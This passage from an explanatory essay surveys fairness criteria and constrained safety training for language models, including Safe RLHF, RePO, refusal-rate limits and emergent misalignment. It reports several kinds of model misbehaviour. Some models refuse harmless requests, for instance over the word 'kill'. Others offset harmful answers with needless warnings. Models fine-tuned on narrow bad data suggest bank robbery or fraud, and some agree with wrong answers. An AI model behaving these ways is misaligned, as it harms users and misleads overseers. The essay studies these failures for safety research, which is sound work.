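Dwork and colleagues propose individual fairness instead, which requires a classifier to treat similar people similarly. Let $d(x,x')$ measure how different two people are for the task at hand, from 0 to 1, and let $M(x)$ be the classifier's distribution over decisions for person $x$. The requirement is

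$$\text{TV}\big(M(x), M(x')\big) \le d(x,x') \quad\text{for every pair of people.}$$

If two applicants differ by 0.1 under $d$, their chances of a loan can differ by at most ten percentage points. This rules out the lottery that gave equally creditworthy people a 68% chance in group A and 100% in group B, at least if $d$ depends only on creditworthiness.

Individual fairness doesn't always produce parity. Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest difference in approval rates it allows between two groups equals the Wasserstein distance between them, measured with $d$. So groups that differ a lot in what $d$ measures can have very different approval rates.

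Choosing the similarity measure $d$ is harder. Dwork and colleagues call this one of the most challenging parts of their proposal and suggest that a regulator or civil rights organisation could supply the measure. *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (2020) notes that the measure can itself be unfair, for example if it uses a biased test to measure student ability. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) adds that a sample of similarity judgements isn't enough to guarantee the condition for every pair, and develops a weaker version that can be learned from samples.

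For language models, writing pairs of similar prompts may be easier than defining a general measure of similarity. Anthropic uses such pairs for political topics. Whoever writes a pair decides that its two requests deserve equally good answers, and a grader can then check whether the answers are equally good.

### Reaching equality by making one group worse off

Making the better-off group worse off can close a gap between groups without helping the worse-off group. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that many fairness methods reach equality through this kind of "levelling down", which sometimes leaves every group worse off. They attribute this to measuring fairness only by how performance or outcomes are distributed between groups. They also find that researchers rarely report the information needed to justify these losses.

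The loan example shows why training doesn't avoid this by itself. The bank approves 50 people in group A and 20 in group B. It could reach demographic parity by lending to 30 more people in group B, all of them low scorers, or by turning away 30 high scorers in group A. Either choice adds 18 mistakes on average, so an objective made of accuracy and parity scores them equally. The lottery that achieved equalized odds also worked mostly by levelling down. Among people who would repay, it cut group A's approval rate from 80% to 54% and raised group B's only from 50% to 54%.

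A minimum for each group removes this incentive. If the bank must approve at least 54% of the people in each group who would repay, it can keep its decisions for group A unchanged and lend to a random 8% of group B's low scorers. Group B gains as much as under the lottery, and group A loses nothing. Goh and colleagues' rate constraints can express such minimums. One of their examples requires a classifier to find at least 90% of the positive cases in each of 50 countries.

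Minimums also have drawbacks. The bank makes about six or seven extra loans, and about five of them default. A minimum set too high may be impossible to meet, and one set too low permits large gaps. The developer also has to decide what level of performance is good enough, which requiring equality avoids.

### Unfairness in combinations of groups

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a population split evenly by gender and, independently, by race. A classifier that approves every black man and white woman but rejects every black woman and white man still satisfies demographic parity for gender and for race, because it approves half of each gender and half of each race.

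*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that, in practice, common fairness methods often satisfy their constraints for single attributes while substantially violating them for combinations of attributes. Shen and colleagues found that training on gender alone cut the gender gap by two thirds but left the gap for gender and race combined almost unchanged.

Adding a constraint for every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical, since 18 yes/no attributes define 262,144 combinations. Kearns and colleagues therefore train two models against each other. An auditor searches for the subgroup with the worst violation, and a learner adjusts the classifier to reduce it. They prove that the auditor's search is as hard as a standard learning problem that has no efficient solution in the worst case. Ordinary learning methods often solve it well enough, however.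 On a data set about crime in US communities, their algorithm approximately equalised false positive rates across every group that a weighted combination of 18 attributes could pick out, and the classifier still made useful predictions.

The protection is weaker for small groups, because the method multiplies each violation by the group's share of the population. With a limit of 0.01, a group that makes up 2% of the population could have a rate 50 percentage points from the average. The developer also has to limit which subgroups are protected. Any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong, so protecting every possible subgroup would require a correct answer for each person.

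Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies the same idea to calibration by requiring scores to be calibrated on every one of a large collection of overlapping subgroups. Suppose 20 of the 80 low scorers in group B are recent immigrants with short credit records, and half of those immigrants would repay. The other 60 have a 10% chance of repaying. The score of 20% is right on average but too low for the immigrants and too high for the others. Checking calibration only on group B as a whole misses this error, but multicalibration catches it if recent immigrants are one of the chosen subgroups.

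A developer can fix such errors one at a time by shifting the scores of the affected subgroup. If the subgroup makes up a share $w$ of the population and its average score is off by $g$, the shift lowers the average Brier score by $wg^2$. For the 20 immigrants among 200 applicants, that is $0.1 \times 0.3^2 = 0.009$. One repair may disturb the calibration of an overlapping group, but every repair lowers the average Brier score. Since that score can't go below zero, the process ends once no subgroup in the collection has a large error. Fixing one subgroup's scores also makes the predictions more accurate overall, so the developer has no reason to meet the constraint by making predictions worse for other groups.

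In this example, the repair also makes loan approvals more equal. The 20 immigrants now have a score of 50% and qualify, so the bank approves 81% of the people in group B who would repay, close to the 80% in group A. But multicalibration doesn't guarantee equal error rates. If all 80 low scorers really had a 20% chance of repaying, their scores would need no repair, and the bank would still turn down half of the people in group B who would repay.

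## Limiting average harm and refusal rates

The multipliers that equalise approval rates between groups can also limit the average harm of a language model's responses. Developers need such a limit because helpfulness and safety often conflict. The most helpful answer to a request for a poison recipe is also the most harmful, and a model that avoided all harm by refusing every request would be useless.

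### How Safe RLHF works

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) scored helpfulness and harmlessness separately in *Safe RLHF*. Crowdworkers ranked pairs of responses once for each quality and labelled each response safe or unsafe. They agreed more often when judging the qualities separately (69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety) than when giving one overall preference (62%). The researchers trained a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model $C$ on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels, so that a harmful response should get a positive cost and a harmless one a negative cost.

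Dai and colleagues first wrote down the goal one would expect, which is to maximise the average reward while keeping the cost of every possible response at or below zero. They then replaced it with

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0,$$

where $d$ is a safety margin. Their reason was practical: reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every response is safe. A batch of samples gives an estimate of an average, and training can follow the gradient of that estimate. The same batch says nothing about harmful responses that it happens not to contain.

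One update goes as follows.

1. The policy responds to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model and the cost model score each response.
3. Training compares both scores with what was predictable from the prompt. This gives each response a reward advantage $A^R$ and a cost advantage $A^C$.
4. Training makes a response more or less probable according to $(A^R - \lambda A^C)/(1+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the multiplier.
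5. The multiplier changes according to $\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda + \alpha\lambda(\bar c + d)$, where $\bar c$ is a moving average of the cost and $\alpha$ is a step size.

Suppose a response is 2 points more helpful than expected and 3 points more harmful. Its combined advantage is +0.33 when $\lambda = 0.5$, so training makes it more probable, but −0.5 when $\lambda = 1$, so training makes it less probable. If the average cost is 5, the margin is zero and $\alpha$ is 0.01, one update raises $\lambda$ from 1 to about 1.05. $\lambda$ keeps rising while the average cost is above the limit and falls once it is below.

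Dai and colleagues ran this procedure three times on Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and wrote new attack prompts before the second and third rounds. On their evaluation prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers labeled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters also found the final model more helpful. These gains can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, since each round also added new data. In a narrower comparison on the first round, they tested seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, and none balanced the two goals as well as the adjustable multiplier.

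In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier leads to the same best policy, so the multiplier should be useful mainly for finding that weight. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) find the weight, which they call a "shadow price for harmfulness", without training the policy. Raising the weight never raises the ideal policy's average harm score, so a binary search using a small set of prompts is enough to find it. The model then samples several responses, and the user gets the one with the highest reward minus weighted harm score.

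### Compensation

A model can meet a limit on its average cost and still give harmful answers. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). In their example, the responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, although the second response is unsafe.

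Training on average harm doesn't discourage a model from offsetting harmful responses with overly cautious ones, because the multiplier weights every point on the harm scale equally. Lowering a harmless response's harm score from −10 to −15 reduces the penalty as much as lowering a harmful response's score from +5 to 0. The first change may be easier for the model to make, for instance by adding warnings to an answer that didn't need them. The model can then end up too cautious on some prompts and unsafe on others, even though its average harm score is acceptable.

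The cost scale causes part of the problem. Dai and colleagues' cost model treats $1/(1+e^{-C})$ as the probability that a response is harmful, so a cost of +5 means a 99.3% chance of harm and a cost of −10 means 0.005%. Lowering a cost from −10 to −15 barely changes the probability of harm. If the developer averaged probabilities instead of costs, the responses with costs of +5 and −10 would average 49.7%, which accurately reflects one harmful response out of two.

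Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, show how widely responses can vary around an average. They sampled five responses to each of 2,000 prompts. The model they judged best under a cost limit of zero had an average cost of −0.58, with a standard deviation of 16.70. If its costs followed a normal distribution, about 49% of its responses would have costs above zero, in the harmful range.

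### Counting only the harmful responses

Peng and colleagues' remedy, rectified policy optimization or RePO, replaces each negative cost with zero before averaging:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) - \lambda\max(C(x,y),0)\big] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

In the example the costs become 0 and 5, with an average of 2.5, so the penalty applies. Making the safe response even safer no longer reduces the penalty. In practice, training splits each batch into safe responses, which get an update for helpfulness only, and unsafe ones, which get the combined update that Safe RLHF uses. The penalty weight $\lambda$ grows with the average positive cost, up to a cap, and never falls.

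Peng and colleagues started one experiment with a model whose average harm score was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with a limit on the average did not make the model any safer, whereas RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses. The table gives their main results. SACPO, another method that limits the average harm score, uses preference pairs instead of reinforcement learning.

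| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe, by the cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% | −0.19 |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | none | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
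| | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% | +2.90 |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF has an average cost almost seven points below zero, yet 23% of its responses are unsafe. On Alpaca, Safe RLHF and RePO reach similar average costs, but 9.4% of responses are unsafe with Safe RLHF and 3.9% with RePO. This suggests that RePO changed the spread of costs and didn't just lower them all. On Llama, the averages differ too much to tell whether RePO had the same effect.

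RePO's results fall short of its theory. Peng and colleagues prove that their objective is equivalent to a limit on every response, but the proof lets the penalty grow without bound, whereas the algorithm caps it. GPT-4 still judged about 30% of RePO's responses unsafe, though on a partly different and perhaps harder set of prompts than the cost model scored. The two sets of ratings differ enough that a developer shouldn't rely on the cost model, which also supplied the training signal, to measure safety.

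### Confidence in the average

Even the average is only an estimate, and a model that meets the limit on sampled prompts may break it on others. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, therefore hold back some prompts for a final test. They train on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic limit, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. The finished model then responds to $m$ held-back prompts, and it passes if

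$$\bar c + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}} \le \tau,$$

where $\bar c$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the costs, $\tau$ is the limit and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. If the model fails, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" and the developer can keep the old model. With a tolerance of 10%, the chance of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most 10%.

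In 30 trials with a small Qwen model, the procedure never returned an unsafe model. If it failed 10% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 30 trials would be only 4%. In single runs with a Llama model at limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, the new method met all five limits, while Safe RLHF met only the first three.

The guarantee assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as the test contained, which people trying to get round the safeguards will not do. It also covers only the average. For the model with an average cost of −0.58 and a standard deviation of 16.70, the upper bound with 4,000 test responses and a tolerance of 10% is $-0.58 + 1.28 \times 16.70/\sqrt{4000}$, or −0.24. The model therefore passes a limit of zero even though roughly half its responses are on the harmful side. More test data gives a more certain estimate of the average but does not prevent safe responses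 from offsetting harmful ones.

### Limits on the worst responses

A developer can instead constrain the distribution of costs. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, sort the costs of the new model and the reference model from lowest to highest and compare them rank by rank. Write $Q(q)$ for the cost that a fraction $q$ of responses don't exceed. Their method, RAD, requires

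$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\theta(q),\,0\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the required improvement and the weights $w(q)$ determine which part of the distribution matters. Equal weights treat all ranks alike. Putting all the weight on the highest costs gives a measure that finance calls conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes.

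With equal weights, a large improvement in the safer response can still make up for a lack of improvement in the harmful one. Suppose the reference model's two responses have costs of 0 and +10, and the new model's have costs of −20 and +10. The average improvement is 10, which meets the $\kappa$ used in the experiments, although the harmful response is as bad as before. The formula counts only improvements, so the requirement would hold even if the harmful response got worse. Chittepu and colleagues report that such worsening typically fades as training converges. If all the weight were on the worse half, the improvement in this example would be zero and the new model would fail the requirement.

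The results for a three-billion-parameter Qwen model fit this. The cost model rated 93% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe. For RAD, the share was 92% with equal weights, 97% with CVaR weights, and only 88% with all the weight near a single rank, where results varied widely between runs. The CVaR model had a higher average cost than the Safe RLHF model, so ranking the two by average cost would favor Safe RLHF even though more of its responses were rated unsafe.

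This caution made the CVaR model less helpful than Safe RLHF, as scored by the reward model. On HarmBench, a set of attack prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini rated the CVaR model's response safer in 29% of comparisons and Safe RLHF's safer in 25%, and the rest were ties. That gap is smaller than the variation between runs.

### A fixed penalty and the case against worst-case limits

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, do away with the adjustable multiplier. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

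$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\max\big(\mathbb{E}[C] - d,\; 0\big)$$

with a constant $\lambda$, where $d$ is now the limit on the average cost. The penalty applies only while the average is over the limit. If it is large enough, breaking the limit can't pay. The most a model could gain is the full range of the reward, so the best policy exceeds the limit by at most that range divided by $\lambda$. With rewards from 0 to 10 and a $\lambda$ of 1,000, the excess is at most 0.01. Pandit and colleagues used a more moderate weight in practice and chose it by experiment.

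The formula resembles RePO's, but it averages the costs before discarding negative values, so very safe responses can offset harmful ones. For costs of −10 and +5 and a limit of zero, RePO's penalty is 2.5 times $\lambda$, while this formula's penalty is zero. CS-RLHF mostly avoids this problem because its cost model outputs a number between 0 and 1, so no response can have a large negative cost. A limit of 0.1 still allows a tenth of the responses to have the maximum cost.

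Pandit and colleagues deliberately keep the limit on the average. They argue that enforcing safety on each sample would require a worst-case constraint over all possible responses and lead to "brittle" optimisation. This is a good objection to a literal worst-case limit, where one wrong score from the cost model could determine the whole result. The objection is weaker against RePO, which averages the positive costs, so one wrong score among thousands has little effect.

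Cost models can also make systematic errors. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to alarming words. It gave a score of 0.80, meaning unsafe, to a reply telling a novelist that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick. Their own cost model, trained only on safe and unsafe labels, gave the reply 0.05. Under RePO, errors like this keep raising the penalty until it reaches its cap, even if the model being trained no longer produces anything harmful.

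In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, CS-RLHF had win rates against Safe RLHF of 59% for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, with ties counted as half a win. CS-RLHF changed both the cost model and the penalty, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

### Two refusal rates instead of one

Limits on harm leave open how often a model should refuse, and a single target rate is a poor way to settle it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 prompts are harmful and the target is a refusal rate of 10%. All of these models meet it:

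| Harmful prompts refused (of 100) | Harmless prompts refused (of 900) | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 10% |
| 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 50 | 10% |
| 0 | 100 | 10% |

If 10% of prompts are harmful, a model can meet a 10% overall refusal rate by refusing exactly those prompts, or by answering all of them and refusing one in nine harmless prompts. A developer therefore has to set the rates separately, for instance by requiring the model to refuse at least 99% of harmful prompts and at most 1% of harmless ones. Separate limits also prevent a reduction in the overall refusal rate from weakening refusals of the most dangerous requests, as happened when one multiplier applied to every prompt.

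Separate limits on the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts also work when the mix of prompts changes. If only 10 prompts in 1,000 are harmful, a model that still refuses 10% of all prompts must refuse at least 90 harmless ones. Under the separate limits, it would refuse at most about 20 prompts in total. The developer still has to label the prompts, and because both rates are averages, a model that refuses 99% of harmful prompts may be answering the worst 1%.

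### Refusing harmless requests

Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal. It often happens when a request resembles a dangerous one. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) gives the example "How do I kill someone in Call of Duty?", which a model may refuse because of the word "kill", even though the question is about a video game. Benchmarks such as XSTest, ORBench and OKTest collect such prompts.

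The form of the training examples may contribute. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) examined 256 examples from a safety-tuning dataset and found that most of those containing a refusal open with it and give the reasons afterwards. A model that learns this pattern has to decide whether to refuse before it has written out any reasons, so superficial cues could easily determine its decision.

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, find that reasoning before answering helps only partly. They argue that the reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model has already made. They gave four open models 1,000 harmful prompts. The models' reasoning rarely explored a harmful interpretation, and when it did, the final answer tended to become harmful too. This is indirect evidence about over-refusal, because none of the prompts was ambiguous.

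The training uses different rewards for harmless and harmful prompts. On harmless prompts, the model earns a reward for a helpful answer, which stops it from learning to refuse everything. On harmful prompts, it earns one reward for a safe answer and another, capped at 0.3, for considering harmful interpretations of the prompt in its reasoning. Considering these interpretations is meant to help the model tell whether the user intended them.

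The first version applied the sum of both rewards to the whole response. The reasoning on harmful prompts became more and more harmful. As a side effect of the per-example rewards, this change spread to reasoning on harmless prompts, and the answers there became less helpful. Kim and Kumar fixed this by applying each reward only to its own part of the response, much as DCPO does not apply its confidence reward to the reasoning. They report that the resulting model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, balances safety and refusals better than other open models of its class and size. Developers who copied the method would have to hide the deliberately harmful reasoning from users.

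Kim and Kumar don't set a target refusal rate. The rates come out of many separate judgements about single answers.

### From refusing to answering safely

Some requests have no correct refusal label. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user could be planning a celebration, doing a school project or building explosives. If a developer labels the prompt harmless, the model may give a bomb-maker exact figures, but if the developer labels it harmful, the model turns the student away.

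Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that a choice between full compliance and outright refusal works badly in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer is often safe but a detailed one would not be. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 to give "safe completions". The training penalises unsafe responses in proportion to their severity and rewards safe ones for helpfulness, including indirect help such as pointing the user to a safer alternative. The grader assesses the model's response, so it doesn't have to guess the user's intent.

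OpenAI compared GPT-5's reasoning model with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, and ran controlled experiments. In GPT-5's system card, OpenAI reports that the new training improved safety, especially on requests with both good and bad uses, made the remaining failures less severe, and made the model much more helpful. Scaling the penalty to severity should make failures milder, because training then discourages severe failures more than mild ones. A refusal rate would not measure these improvements. Once a model can give partial answers, fewer refusals no longer imply more harm, and neither a high nor a low refusal rate is a good measure of safety.

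The right amount of caution also depends on who is asking. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra (2026) describes training the model so that it can refuse a broader range of requests that could be used for good or harm when a user is flagged as potentially high risk. A single refusal rate over all users would combine these settings and would change whenever OpenAI flagged more people.

### When a limit on the average is acceptable

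If harm scores measure damage on a consistent scale, the average score times the number of responses is the total damage. Limiting the total is reasonable for mild harms. Suppose a needlessly rude reply scores 1 and a reply that helps someone injure people scores 1,000. Over a million responses, an average limit of 0.01 allows 10,000 rude replies or ten dangerous ones. Many developers could accept the rude replies, at least for a while, but hardly any would accept the dangerous ones.

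Raising the harm score of a dangerous reply to a million would make the same limit strict enough, since it would then allow only one such reply in a hundred million responses. But a sample would almost never contain a reply that rare, so the developer would have little idea whether the model met the limit. Severe harms therefore need a penalty on each response during training, and probably a lot of searching for the prompts that cause them.

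How harm is spread across users matters as much as its severity. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful and the failures are scattered at random, a person who sends ten messages has about a 1% chance of getting a harmful reply. If one user in 1,000 writes about suicide and all the failures occur in replies to those users, each of them gets a harmful reply. The average is the same in both cases, but separate limits for each kind of harm and each vulnerable group would expose the difference.

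A limit on average harm, like Safe RLHF's, is adequate for mild harms with no particular victim, though it's better if the harm score can't go below zero. For anything worse, I would expect a developer to score individual responses by severity and keep the average as a rough check.

Dai and colleagues recommend also checking prompts and responses outside the model, which can stop a single dangerous answer that a limit on average harm would let through.

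## Protecting behaviours that training was not meant to change

Developers who adjust a model's refusals or tone usually want its other behaviours to stay the same, but these often shift, even when every token of every training answer has a target.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and also produced it by training on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and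 counterfeiting. Training on correct advice had no such effect, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, measured the effect in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it on 5,400 bad answers from one field, then asked it eight general questions, each in three formats. Another model scored the responses, which counted as misaligned if they were coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. The misalignment rate was 0.1% before this training, 4% after training on insecure code, 20% after bad medical advice, 25% after bad legal advice and 26% after bad security advice.

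Each training answer specified exactly what the model should write, but all the questions came from one field. The training data didn't cover how to answer someone who needed money, so the parameters shared across topics determined that answer.

A much less detailed signal can do the same damage. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, using reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate advice. Each response got a single score, yet misalignment spread in many of the fields they tried. They concluded that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it internally. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, to find that representation in GPT-4o. Strengthening one feature, which they called a toxic persona, made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned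 models behave better.

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* offers a related explanation. A model can learn to give bad advice in only one field, but becoming generally bad fits the training data better for the same amount of change to the weights, and is more stable.

The effect may be less robust than these results suggest. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately, but most of this came from a difference in response length between the two sets of examples. With lengths equalised, the models could be repeatedly misaligned and realigned. This is a reason for caution about a more hopeful result from Wang and colleagues, who used about 200 benign examples to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code.

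### A KL penalty on the training prompts

Kaczér and colleagues compared several ways of teaching a model a narrow behaviour without it spreading. Bad advice stands in for any unusual behaviour a customer might want a model to learn, so a good method keeps the last column of the table high and the other two low. The figures are averages over the four fields, with one training run per method in each.

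| Protection | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Bad answers in the trained field |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty on the training prompts | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| "Evil" direction added during training | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| 5% ordinary data, chosen at random | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
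| The same prompts, answered by the original model | 1.9% | 14.5% | 36.6% |
| 5% ordinary data, selected | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

The KL penalty on the training prompts removed over 90% of the misalignment, but it also nearly halved how much of the narrow behaviour the model learned. This is expected, because it penalises every change on those prompts, including the one the developer wants.

A KL penalty can prevent a model from learning the new behaviour almost entirely. In an arithmetic task where "+" and the other operators swapped meanings, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while the model trained with the penalty stayed at 0% to 1%. The penalty did not reduce accuracy on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, where the model scored 44.6% with it and 41.6% without. The penalty is therefore a concern mainly when the original model would almost never produce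 the new behaviour.

A KL penalty protects these behaviours only while it is applied. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes using a KL penalty to train a model to be misaligned in only one field. When training continued without the penalty, the model went back to being misaligned in general.

### A KL penalty on other prompts

A developer can leave the training prompts free to change and apply the penalty to a separate set $A$, on which the model should behave as before:

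$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in A}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Researchers tried this on Qwen3-8B, training it on bad medical advice and using about 300 examples of good behaviour as the set $A$. They compared seven methods, including more elaborate ones such as holding the model's internal representations in place or removing the part of each update that pointed along the gradient on the alignment examples. The plain KL penalty gave the best trade-off between learning the medical behaviour and staying aligned elsewhere, although no method avoided the trade-off completely.

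The penalty also did better than mixing the same 300 examples into the training data. Mixing trains the model to reproduce the specific answers in those examples. The model had not written these answers, so learning them changed its behaviour. The penalty instead compares the model's full next-token distribution with the original model's. Its advantage might be smaller if the original model had written the answers.

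The choice of prompts matters a lot. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a small Gemma model on problems about greatest common divisors. Users in the training data sometimes proposed an answer, which was always correct, so the examples only showed the model agreeing. After training, the model also agreed with wrong answers, including ones about capital cities and medicine. Examples of correcting people about capital cities did little to fix this on the divisor problems, which needed their own examples.

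### Mixing in other data

Adding ordinary examples to the training data penalises changes to the model's general behaviour. In Kaczér and colleagues' tests, adding 5% random instruction data cut misalignment from 18.8% to 2.2% without slowing learning of the narrow task. But the model remained as incoherent as before, and larger amounts of instruction data made it less coherent.

They then selected the examples. For each one, they measured the loss of several deliberately misaligned models and the loss of the aligned model, and ranked examples by

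$$s = \frac{\bar L_{\text{misaligned}} - L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}} + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. A high score means that a misaligned model would find the answer surprising, so becoming misaligned would raise the loss on it. Many of the top examples were refusals, which made the model answer general questions oddly, so the team filtered them out. The selected data roughly halved the remaining misalignment and improved coherence. It also worked for insecure code, although the misaligned models used for the ranking had learned from other fields.

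*Activation Oracles* (2025) reports a similar effect from mixing in chat data. Of six models trained on risky or harmful advice, only one showed significant emergent misalignment, at 18%.

### On-policy training

Reinforcement learning tends to preserve a model's other abilities better than supervised fine-tuning. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, applying both methods to each task with dozens of settings. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a reward for correctness and no KL penalty. As the new skill improved, scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed in these runs but fell in the supervised ones.

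Of the quantities Shenfeld and colleagues tested, the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the *new* task best predicted such losses. The size of the change to the weights predicted them poorly. To study this further, they trained a small network to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct response to a picture of an even digit, so many different output distributions achieved perfect accuracy.

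Suppose the original network, shown a 4, answers "4" with probability 0.60, "2" with probability 0.01, other even digits with 0.09 and odd digits with 0.30. Three ways of always being right differ greatly in their distance from it:

| Trained behaviour | Divergence from the original (nats) |
|---|---|
| Any even digit, in the original proportions | $-\ln 0.70 = 0.36$ |
| Always "4" | $-\ln 0.60 = 0.51$ |
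| Always "2" | $-\ln 0.01 = 4.6$ |

The first row shows the solution that changes the model least when every response must meet a constraint. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to this solution even without a penalty for moving away from the original model. On-policy training rarely reinforces a response that the model almost never gives, whereas supervised labels can train the model towards any row, including the last.

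When the team chose labels that followed the first row, supervised training caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In this experiment, a per-example target was the safest option, provided someone knew which target was closest to the original model.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested which ingredient of reinforcement learning is responsible. The table shows the gain on the trained task, then the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points, for Llama 3.1 8B. The supervised answers came from a larger Llama model. REINFORCE is an older algorithm that doesn't compare responses within a group.

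| Trained task | Supervised | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | +25.2 / 27.8 lost | +17.8 / 7.7 lost | +18.4 / 3.4 lost |
| General knowledge | +11.1 / 38.5 lost | +8.6 / none | +14.6 / none |
| Arithmetic puzzles | +25.5 / 36.4 lost | +7.5 / none | +60.4 / none |

Models trained with REINFORCE learned less than those trained with GRPO but forgot little, so the protection doesn't come from GRPO's way of computing advantages. Removing the KL penalty also made little difference, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions. On-policy data is therefore the most likely reason the models forget so little. Shenfeld and colleagues reached the same conclusion by comparing methods with and without negative examples.

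However, the responses have to be recent. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on correct responses that the original model had generated before training. According to the theory, these responses follow the smallest-change distribution exactly, yet the models forgot a great deal. A one-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on general knowledge lost 34.6 points on other tasks and ended with a divergence of 39, compared with 4 for GRPO. Most likely, repeated updates on a fixed set of answers moved the model well past the distribution that produced them. When the team generated new responses at the start of each pass through the data, supervised training caused little or no forgetting and took much less computation than sampling at every step.

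Divergence was also a weaker predictor of forgetting in their experiments, with a correlation of 0.52. Supervised training on the larger Llama's answers sometimes caused more divergence but less forgetting than training on the model's own old answers. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, even on-policy reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting when the new behaviour was far from anything the model already did.

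Training a model on its own responses does not protect it against a bad reward. The o3-mini models that became broadly misaligned were trained this way. Most of these experiments mainly measured whether models retained benchmark skills, which is different from retaining good behaviour.

### Inoculation prompting

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) change only the training prompts. They add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, train as usual, and leave the instruction out when people use the model.

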